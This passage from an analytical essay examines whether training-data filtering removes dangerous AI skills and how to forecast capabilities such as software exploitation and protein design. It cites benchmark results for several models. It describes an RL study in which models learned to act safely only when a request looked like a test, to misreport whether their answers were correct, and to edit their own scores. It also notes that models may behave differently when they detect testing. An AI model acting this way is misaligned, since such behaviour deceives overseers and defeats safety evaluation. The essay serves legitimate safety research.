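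The skills behind a general ability, by contrast, help a model predict text on many subjects. Being able to follow a long chain of cause and effect, for example, helps it predict detective stories, legal judgments and computer manuals. Deleting one subject removes only a small part of the text that trains the skill, and a classifier for that subject isn't designed to mark the rest. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their classifier, which recognises text by its connection to medical knowledge, may miss text that contributes to the ability without looking medical.

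Most abilities combine the two. How well a filter works then depends on how many facts are missing and how easily the model can test a guess. A model can find the missing details far more easily if it can test them one at a time than if it must guess them all together, as with the ten-digit lock code. Withholding facts offers the most protection when each test would take weeks in a laboratory, and very little when an agent can run a program and see immediately whether it worked.

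The experiments in which filtering looks most effective tested factual knowledge, the kind of ability filtering should remove most easily. Rathi and Radford observe that many existing tests have the same bias, because they measure whether a model has lost knowledge but not whether it can still do something that would normally require that knowledge.

### A filter for hacking skills

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported the results of filtering for hacking, an ability that depends much more on reasoning. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and RL environments of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and gave both the same test.

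In the test, the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered version still solved 81.0%.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Further training therefore added 57.2 percentage points without the cuts and 47.7 with them, or about 83% as much. Most of the improvement in hacking came with the rest of the training, without the security material Moonshot had removed. O'Brien calls the filter's effect "pretty weak" and cites the model as an example of how headlines about filtering can mislead.

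The experiments differ in too many ways besides subject to show that filtering works for biology and fails for hacking. K3.1 Pro is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. It is also a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The filter could not remove what K3 had already learned in its original pretraining, so some of the surviving skill may come from security text in that earlier training data. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, which makes it more like the open-book questions that filtered models answered well.

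Telling these explanations apart would require training a large model from scratch without security text. O'Brien has said he wants to know whether such filtering could remove hacking skills without harming ordinary programming. He thought it might be difficult, but said he had expected filtering to be difficult in biology too. If the skill comes mainly from reading and testing code, a developer could remove it only by also removing much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

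## Dangerous skills that nobody set out to train

Moonshot AI tried to remove a model's hacking skill while keeping its programming skill, and most of the hacking skill survived. Six months earlier, Anthropic had improved the programming and reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and the model also became far better at attacking software. Carlini and colleagues write that its security skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If they are right, developers can't assume that a model will gain only the skills they intend to train. The case may also count against the reward version of the claim, but that depends on what the training rewarded, which is harder to find out.

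Attacking software usually takes two skills. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could misuse, and then develops an exploit, a working way to misuse it. Ordinary programming often involves looking for flaws but seldom requires developing an exploit.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding software flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. It produced working exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the test as five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, or 250 in all, which would make its success rate about 72%.

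The test left out some of the defences that protect a real browser, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

Anthropic also ran both models on other tests. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two harder benchmarks developed by academic researchers. In ExploitGym, a model must produce working exploits for 898 known flaws. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the last row of the table shows how many of them gave a model complete control.

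| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench: complete control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

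The smallest relative improvement is on CyberGym, the only one of these tests that doesn't require an exploit.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own evaluation in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network where an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took full control in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

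The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The following month, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

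Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a different conclusion about each of the two skills. Across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% range is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear lead.

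Progress in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 organisations recorded serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their software, so extra searching could explain much of the rise. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and raised four false alarms. One security company claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples.

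The clearest jump was therefore in the skill that ordinary programming needs least. This fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that repair tasks rewarded Mythos Preview for finding flaws and the rest followed. However, earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, so that skill had less room to improve.

Later models scored higher. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. So the skill isn't peculiar to one model or company. But these results are weaker evidence that models acquire such skills without being trained for them, because by then developers knew what such models could do and may have deliberately trained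 some of them for security work.

### How general improvement can look like a new skill

On a long task, a moderate improvement at each step can produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds with probability

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about once in 165 attempts. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it succeeds in about 74% of attempts. The numbers are invented, but they give success rates close to those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the Firefox test, and the second model has no skill that the first one lacked.

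AISI's network simulation shows a similar pattern. The average number of completed steps rose by about 38% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the share of attempts that reached the end rose from zero to 30%. On ExploitBench, which scores 16 separate abilities, every model could at least trigger the flaws, but the models differed in how much further they got.

Carlini and colleagues describe writing exploits as a mostly mechanical process of combining well-understood components. In Qu's terms, Opus 4.6 may already have had most of the primitives but produced very few complete solutions. But some of the combinations Mythos Preview found were new. An ExploitBench researcher had privately discussed a possible exploit with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, although no public source described the technique.

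Anthropic's general index of progress, which combines many tests, rose at the same time as the security scores. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when that period is taken to begin. A broad improvement in reasoning and programming would raise both the index and the security scores. A training run that improved reasoning and happened to include more security tasks would do the same, so the timing can't show which occurred.

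Broad improvement also doesn't extend to every skill. Zhai and colleagues found that RL on searching left a model's mathematical ability unchanged. Exploits and repairs have much more in common than searching and mathematics do. To write either an exploit or a repair, a model must work out exactly what a program will do with an unusual input, try it, and revise its guess.

### Untargeted and unrewarded skills

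A skill is untargeted if nobody designed the training to produce it, and unrewarded if having it doesn't improve the training score. Riding boxes in hide-and-seek, for example, was untargeted but rewarded. One would find out whether a skill was targeted by asking the developers what they intended, and whether it was rewarded by examining the tasks and the grader.

Mythos Preview's security skills may be similar, since Anthropic has said only that it did not explicitly train for them. Some reports have turned this into a much stronger claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for example, says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks.

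Training could have rewarded the skills in at least two ways. The first is through text prediction. The public internet contains a lot of writing about past software flaws and attacks, and a model predicts this text better if it understands how they work. Mythos Preview had apparently learned from such material, because when testers asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published guides. It can't have read about the flaws it discovered, since nobody knew of them, but Carlini and colleagues attribute language models' ability to find flaws partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

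RL on programming is the other likely source. Even a task with no connection to security can reward a model for locating a fault and proving that it is real. Automatic tools can also confirm certain memory errors very reliably. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox's developers were real. An AI developer could easily use automatic tools like these to grade bug-finding tasks, and might regard the tasks as practice in writing reliable software.

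Outsiders can't check how much of this happened. Anthropic describes the training data only as a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. It attributes the faster rise of its index to particular advances by human researchers but has kept the details confidential. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed too.

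If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case shows that a model can acquire skills nobody set out to train. It is still consistent with the claim that models acquire only skills that training rewards, because both the text and the coding tasks could have rewarded much of what an attack requires. Developing a complete exploit fits that claim least well, though training may have rewarded all its components.

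### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Training four models from scratch, with the same design and amount of data, would be much more informative than before-and-after scores. The first model's training would include everything. The second would have no pretraining text about security, the third no RL tasks that depend on finding or demonstrating a security flaw, and the fourth neither. If the second model were much worse than the first at developing exploits, the skill would depend on what people have written about security. If the third were much worse than the first, the skill would depend on direct rewards during RL.

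If the fourth model did about as well as the first, that would strongly support Anthropic's explanation, because general programming and reasoning would have been enough. The result wouldn't refute the reward version, though, because ordinary debugging would still have rewarded the skill's components.

To challenge the reward version, researchers would have to erase the fourth model's ability to develop exploits and then measure its score on the original training tasks. An unchanged score would mean that training had produced an ability it didn't reward. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because current methods of erasing a skill can damage related ones, and exploit development may overlap too much with debugging for the two to be separated.

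Moonshot AI's comparison covers only part of this experiment, because both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro started from a model that had already completed its original pretraining. The biology filtering experiments trained models from scratch, but they tested factual knowledge rather than a skill that relies so heavily on reasoning.

### Protein design by a general-purpose model

OpenAI reported a comparable case in biology in November 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein can attach to. Researchers usually design new proteins with specialised models, and OpenAI had earlier trained its own, GPT-4b micro, on protein data. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

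A protein that attaches to a medical target is not dangerous in itself and may be the first step towards a drug, but safety testers watch the ability to design one because someone could misuse it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* assesses protein design along with other abilities relevant to biological misuse, and finds that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model, already excelled at designing proteins.

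In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five human target proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs and found evidence of binding in 35, or 10.9%. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026), 18 of the 35 were for one target and only one was for another.

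凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the whole system and doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

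A second experiment tested sequence design. The models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound to it. In a similar test with fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher partly because the models started from antibodies that already worked.

An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs on a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised examples may have influenced some of its benchmark results, and reports that the models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

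This is weaker evidence of an untargeted skill than the Mythos Preview case. OpenAI claims that the models could generate designs without calling on a specialised biology model, but that could also be true of a model that had practised protein design for months. The claim doesn't show how much protein data the general models were trained on, or whether they practised biology tasks during RL.

The case is more useful as a test of the content version. For one target, the model proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit. Published physics, chemistry and biology imply much about which shapes could fit, so a model can partly work out a design by computation. But only laboratory tests could show which designs worked, and about nine in ten designs showed no evidence of binding.

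### Environments that reward more than their designers intended

In the Mythos Preview case, tasks that worked exactly as intended may have produced the unintended skills. A flawed environment can go further and reward behaviour that its designers were trying to prevent. Researchers at IBM and the University of Notre Dame studied this in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They deliberately built four environments with loopholes and trained language models in them with RL. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the four:

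- In the first, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and a model could earn rewards by behaving safely only when the style suggested a test.
- In the second, a model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct, with only occasional audits.
- In the third, a model wrote summaries, and its reward depended on how many short sequences of words matched a reference text.
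- In the fourth, a model submitted programs in a file that also had a field for the score, which it could change.

A small change in the rules can decide whether a loophole pays. Suppose a model in the second environment gets 1 point for claiming that a wrong answer is right, loses 4 points if an audit catches the false claim, and gets nothing for admitting the mistake. If auditors check a share q of the answers, a false claim earns on average

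(1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q.

With audits of one answer in ten, lying earns half a point on average, so training favours it. With audits of one in four, it loses a quarter of a point. The designers want honesty in both cases, but only the second environment rewards it. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the experiment.)

The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In the first two environments, a model typically found the loophole by chance, earned a reward and then used it more often, as the reach version would predict. In the summary task, matching more words raised the score from the start, so the model could learn to exploit this gradually. In some cases, scores on the intended task stayed the same or rose while the model exploited the loophole, so a developer who watched only those scores would have noticed nothing wrong.

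Learning one exploit sometimes helped a model with another. The paper's summary calls this transfer "structured but limited", a more cautious description than the one in IBM Research's article, which presents the exploits as broadly transferable skills. A second model also picked up the exploits when researchers trained it on the outputs of a model that had learned them. In several cases, the exploits were harder to remove from a model that had learned them through RL than from one that had learned them from another model's outputs.

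These experiments don't show how much of the change in behavior came from new capability. A model that edits its score after RL may already have been able to do so, and RL may only have made it more likely to try. Researchers could test this by directly asking the model from before RL to find and use the loophole. If it succeeds, RL mainly changed the model's inclination. If it still fails after many attempts and careful elicitation, RL probably added some skill.

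Untargeted skills also differ from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2026) describes a related effect, in which models become less aligned as their reasoning gets stronger, particularly when they use certain patterns of reasoning. Both effects change what a model is inclined to do, and they can appear without any new dangerous ability.

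The reverse can also happen. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially every measure it had, while the model's ability to attack software rose sharply. The company still thought Mythos Preview probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any model it had released before, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

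## What this means for forecasting capabilities

Anthropic learned how well Mythos Preview could attack software by testing the trained model. A forecaster needs an estimate before the model exists, and each version of the claim suggests different evidence to examine. Under the content version, the forecaster asks which facts the training data contains or implies. Under the reward version, they check the tasks and graders for skills that would raise the score. Under the reach version, they look for tasks that the current model completes once in a hundred or a thousand attempts, because further training can most easily make those successes common.

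Outsiders rarely have the information to forecast capabilities from a model's training environment, so many forecasts just extend a line through past test scores. This method requires no theory about environments, but it assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue.

### Listing the training environments

A complete list of a developer's data, tasks and graders would help forecast capabilities under both the content version and the reward version, but outsiders don't get one. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL environments. They report that developers make some environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even the startups often don't know how a customer uses the environments it buys.

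Prices and spending still give forecasters some evidence about training environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with outside vendors at only tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. The $1 billion figure describes a plan and Wing VC's figure is an investor's estimate, so forecasters can't rely heavily on either.

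If a developer spent $1 billion on tasks alone, it could buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Training on them would cost even more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing power per task, or $1.2 billion for 500,000 tasks and $12 billion for 5 million. OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A developer's task purchases are therefore weak evidence about its future models unless it also has the computing power to train on them.

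A small purchase of training tasks can measurably improve a model in one domain. The data company Mercor had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks for training an open Qwen model. Mercor reported that the model's success rate on 480 other tasks then rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). At the usual prices, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. The market research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026, though this covers every kind of expert data it sells.

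What developers ask for can be more informative than how much they spend. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, reports that the Chinese company Tencent asked vendors for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Such a request is good reason to expect progress in hacking. A request that omits cybersecurity is much weaker evidence that hacking won't improve. EconoTimes relays a caution that coding work alone doesn't necessarily give a model hacking skills, but Mythos Preview gained them without explicit training, so a request for "software repair" data doesn't settle whether a model will learn to hack.

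The list also has to cover every stage of training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL drove 18 months of gains. Someone who knew all of GPT-4o's pretraining text but nothing about the RL would have had little basis for predicting those gains.

### Measuring what a model can almost do

Developers already choose training tasks much as the reach version suggests. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the impossible ones become learnable as the model improves on the rest. Forecasters can use success rates to predict which dangerous tasks a model could soon learn. If a model completes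 a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts, the next round of training could make the model reliable at it, provided the developer has similar tasks to train on.

This method would have given some warning of Mythos Preview's capabilities. Opus 4.6 had already produced two working exploits on the Firefox test. But it never gained complete control on ExploitBench, so a forecaster who counted only complete successes there would have had no warning. ExploitBench and AISI's simulated network attack both give partial credit, which can reveal progress before the first full success.

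A run of failures sets only a loose limit. If all n attempts fail, the highest success rate p that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

or roughly 3/n. A thousand failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made a thousand attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A tester who wants to rule out such an attacker has to make far more attempts than the attacker would. After 100,000 failures, the attacker's chance is at most about 3%.

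Testing the component skills should help too, but the evidence for that comes from artificial tasks like Qu's, and it is not obvious how to divide a real attack into such skills.

### Extrapolating a general score

Using existing tests is cheaper. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score is useful for forecasting only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, the median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also finds strong correlations between scores, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks.

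Some of this agreement only reflects progress over time. The leading models of 2025 beat those of 2019 at nearly everything, so two benchmarks that cover both years will rank models alike even if they test unrelated skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the strongest common factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The second factor, which is barely distinguishable from noise, picks out Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Researchers disagree on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, of which one found three factors and the other found only one.

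Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

In a deep world, dangerous skills rise with the general score whatever the developer trains on, so a list of training environments is of little use for forecasting. The list is a better guide than the score in a contingent world, where developers have to train for each improvement separately. Epoch AI counts the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, and one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities. Mythos Preview is evidence for something closer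 to the deep world, at least within software, if Anthropic's account of its training is right. Perhaps closely related skills rise together while distant ones need separate work, which would also fit the transfer experiments.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares progress across domains using nine benchmarks. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For science questions, competition mathematics and programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through websites and on-screen controls were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double.

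A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years of progress at one doubling every four months. A forecaster using the general trend can therefore predict the speed of progress in a new domain fairly well and still get the date wrong by years. They need at least one measurement from that domain to know the starting level.

### Twenty steps

A forecaster who extrapolates a general score also has to allow for the multiplying of steps, which may explain much of the jump in exploits from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If an attack has 20 steps and each succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability

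r²⁰.

This comes to 12% at 90% reliability per step and 82% at 99%. Suppose training halves the failure rate per step every six months (an invented figure), starting from 40%.

| Month | Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 6 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 90% | 12% |
| 18 | 95% | 36% |
| 24 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 30 | 98.75% | 78% |

A tester who makes ten attempts on each date will probably see no successes on the first two dates, one on the third and about six on the fifth. The model would seem to have acquired a new ability, although its rate of improvement never changed. Someone who had measured the individual steps from the start could have predicted the last column.

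METR suggests that long tasks may be harder for models because they multiply many steps in this way, an idea it credits to Toby Ord. On Ord's account, a model with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). METR fits a different curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h))),

where β, which describes how quickly success falls with length, averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. Both formulas give 50% when t equals h. For a task eight times as long, however, Ord's formula gives 0.4% and METR's gives 14%. Rare successes on very hard tasks are what matter most for dangerous capabilities, and there the two estimates differ by a factor of 36.

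Real attacks don't fit the 20-step formula exactly. An agent may notice a mistake and go back, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. One step may also need an idea the model never has, and then making the other 19 more reliable doesn't help.

We also choose arbitrarily which measure of progress to call steady. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. Forecasters can partly address this by converting the general score into an expected result on the test they care about. Epoch AI does this by fitting a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark. Where a curve is steep, a small rise in the general score predicts a large rise in the benchmark result.

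### Extrapolating the dangerous skill itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published useful data on how quickly AI models are improving at hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. Experts either did the tasks while being timed or estimated how long they would take. AISI then calculated the length of task that the leading models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

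Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. A year of growth would raise that to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 is a rough starting point, since other models had advanced the frontier before Mythos Preview came out, but AISI also finds the two new models well above the trend it fitted to all the leading models.

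Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% range of one to five. Extending the trend would therefore have given the right direction but dates that were several months too late. A government that had planned for capabilities to arrive a year ahead of the trend would have been ready for both models on Epoch AI's central estimates, although the range for Mythos Preview extends to 13 months.

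AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, and it has the least data at the level of the leading models. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12, so nobody can calculate how much further Mythos Preview's horizon extends. METR has had the same problem with software tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 were advancing through tasks of one to four hours, and that METR's set contained only 14 of these. But AISI found that leaving out any one earlier model changed its estimate of the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results.

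AISI's numbers also understate what the models can do. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, but a well-funded attacker would have no reason to keep to that limit. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that more would probably still help.

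The top of the scale can also mislead forecasters. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws permit the full attack that the test demands, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. On that basis, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of what is achievable, rather than 17%. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4%, which is about two-thirds of the achievable maximum. A forecaster who expected scores to keep rising to 100% would overestimate how much longer the test could measure progress.

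After a jump, it is easier to predict how the skill will spread. AISI tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, when it was the best open-weight model for hacking, and found it was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In earlier tests, the lag was six to ten months. Defenders can use this lag to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model comparable to the leading closed ones.

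### Whether anyone predicted the 2026 jump

Several people predicted that AI would get better at hacking. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, recalls that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had feared advanced AI would discover large numbers of unknown software flaws. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, describes an imaginary model whose training in programming and web browsing also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic later reported a similar effect in a real model.

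Test results also gave warning signs. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February 2026. That same month, AISI revised its estimate from 8 months to 4.7, which meant progress was speeding up.

Size and timing were harder to predict. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked when three of the *AI 2027* authors expected an AI system to have a related skill, matching the best programmers at any coding task. All three moved their dates the wrong way during 2025, to later, and two moved them earlier again in early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. AISI's trend, which is precise enough to check, fell well short of what happened.

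The trend failed to predict the jump even though AISI was measuring the right skill and had good access to the models. AISI's tasks couldn't show what Anthropic was about to change in training. A forecaster who also considered Opus 4.6's rare successes on Firefox would have had better reason to expect a jump, but could not have known which model would make it.

### How long a new test stays hard

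A public test can become outdated quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the next major model, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3%, again on the standard setup.

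Once a test is public, developers can build or buy environments that resemble it. METR says benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through RL. Anyone who wanted to could train a model for a test of a dangerous skill in the same way, so forecasters should treat a low score on a new test as temporary, especially when a program can grade the task. We can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone whether OpenAI's models practised on similar games or just became better at reasoning.

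Part of the rise came from changes to the test setup rather than from training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a similar change. On the standard setup, Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning it was allowed, and fell to 17.5% at the low setting.

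These changes are elicitation, and anyone with access to a model can attempt them after the developer has finished testing. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands Agents' tools and 30.16% on the standard setup. Tools can also supply information that a filter had kept out of training. A forecast should therefore specify the setup as well as the model, and dangerous-capability tests should use the best setup an attacker could plausibly build. All such measurements are less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in a test than in use.

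ARC-AGI-3 also resembles an experiment Epoch AI proposed for telling the deep world from the contingent one. Epoch suggested giving models an unusual test and seeing whether their scores followed general ability. In March, the result seemed to favour the contingent world, since models that excelled elsewhere could hardly play the games. But OpenAI's two settings removed much of the difficulty without teaching the model anything, so the low scores partly reflected the setup.

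### "It was never trained for this"

Developers might argue that a system is safe because nobody trained it to do anything dangerous. This argument works for AlphaZero because DeepMind controlled everything AlphaZero learned from, and the system can't look anything up and can only output moves.

For a language model, the same argument usually relies on what the developer intended to teach, which is the wrong thing to check. GPT-3 could write programs although OpenAI had not set out to train it to do so. To apply the argument to hacking, a developer would have to show that neither the pretraining text nor any grader rewarded the skill or its main components. Training on debugging rewards many of those components, so developers can rarely show this for a model that is useful to programmers.

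A limited training environment is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when that capability depends on facts nobody can work out by reasoning. A developer who has removed those facts from the training data can reasonably claim that the model lacks the capability, as long as the model can't find them online, receive them in a prompt or recover them through quick trial and error.

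A third form of the argument is that the model has the facts and components but never puts them together. This can be true, as Qu's models show, but only of a particular model at a particular time. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, finished a simulated attack that the earlier version couldn't. The XLand agent learned to steer another player after half an hour of extra training. Anyone making this argument therefore has to retest the model after each round of training and each new set of tools. For an open-weight model, they also have to allow for further training by anyone who downloads it.

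How close a model gets to completing a task matters as much as whether it completes it. Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's 32-step network attack, so a developer could truthfully have said that the model couldn't do it, but it got through 16 steps on average. A model that stalls at the second step would be much more reassuring, even though both have a completion rate of zero.
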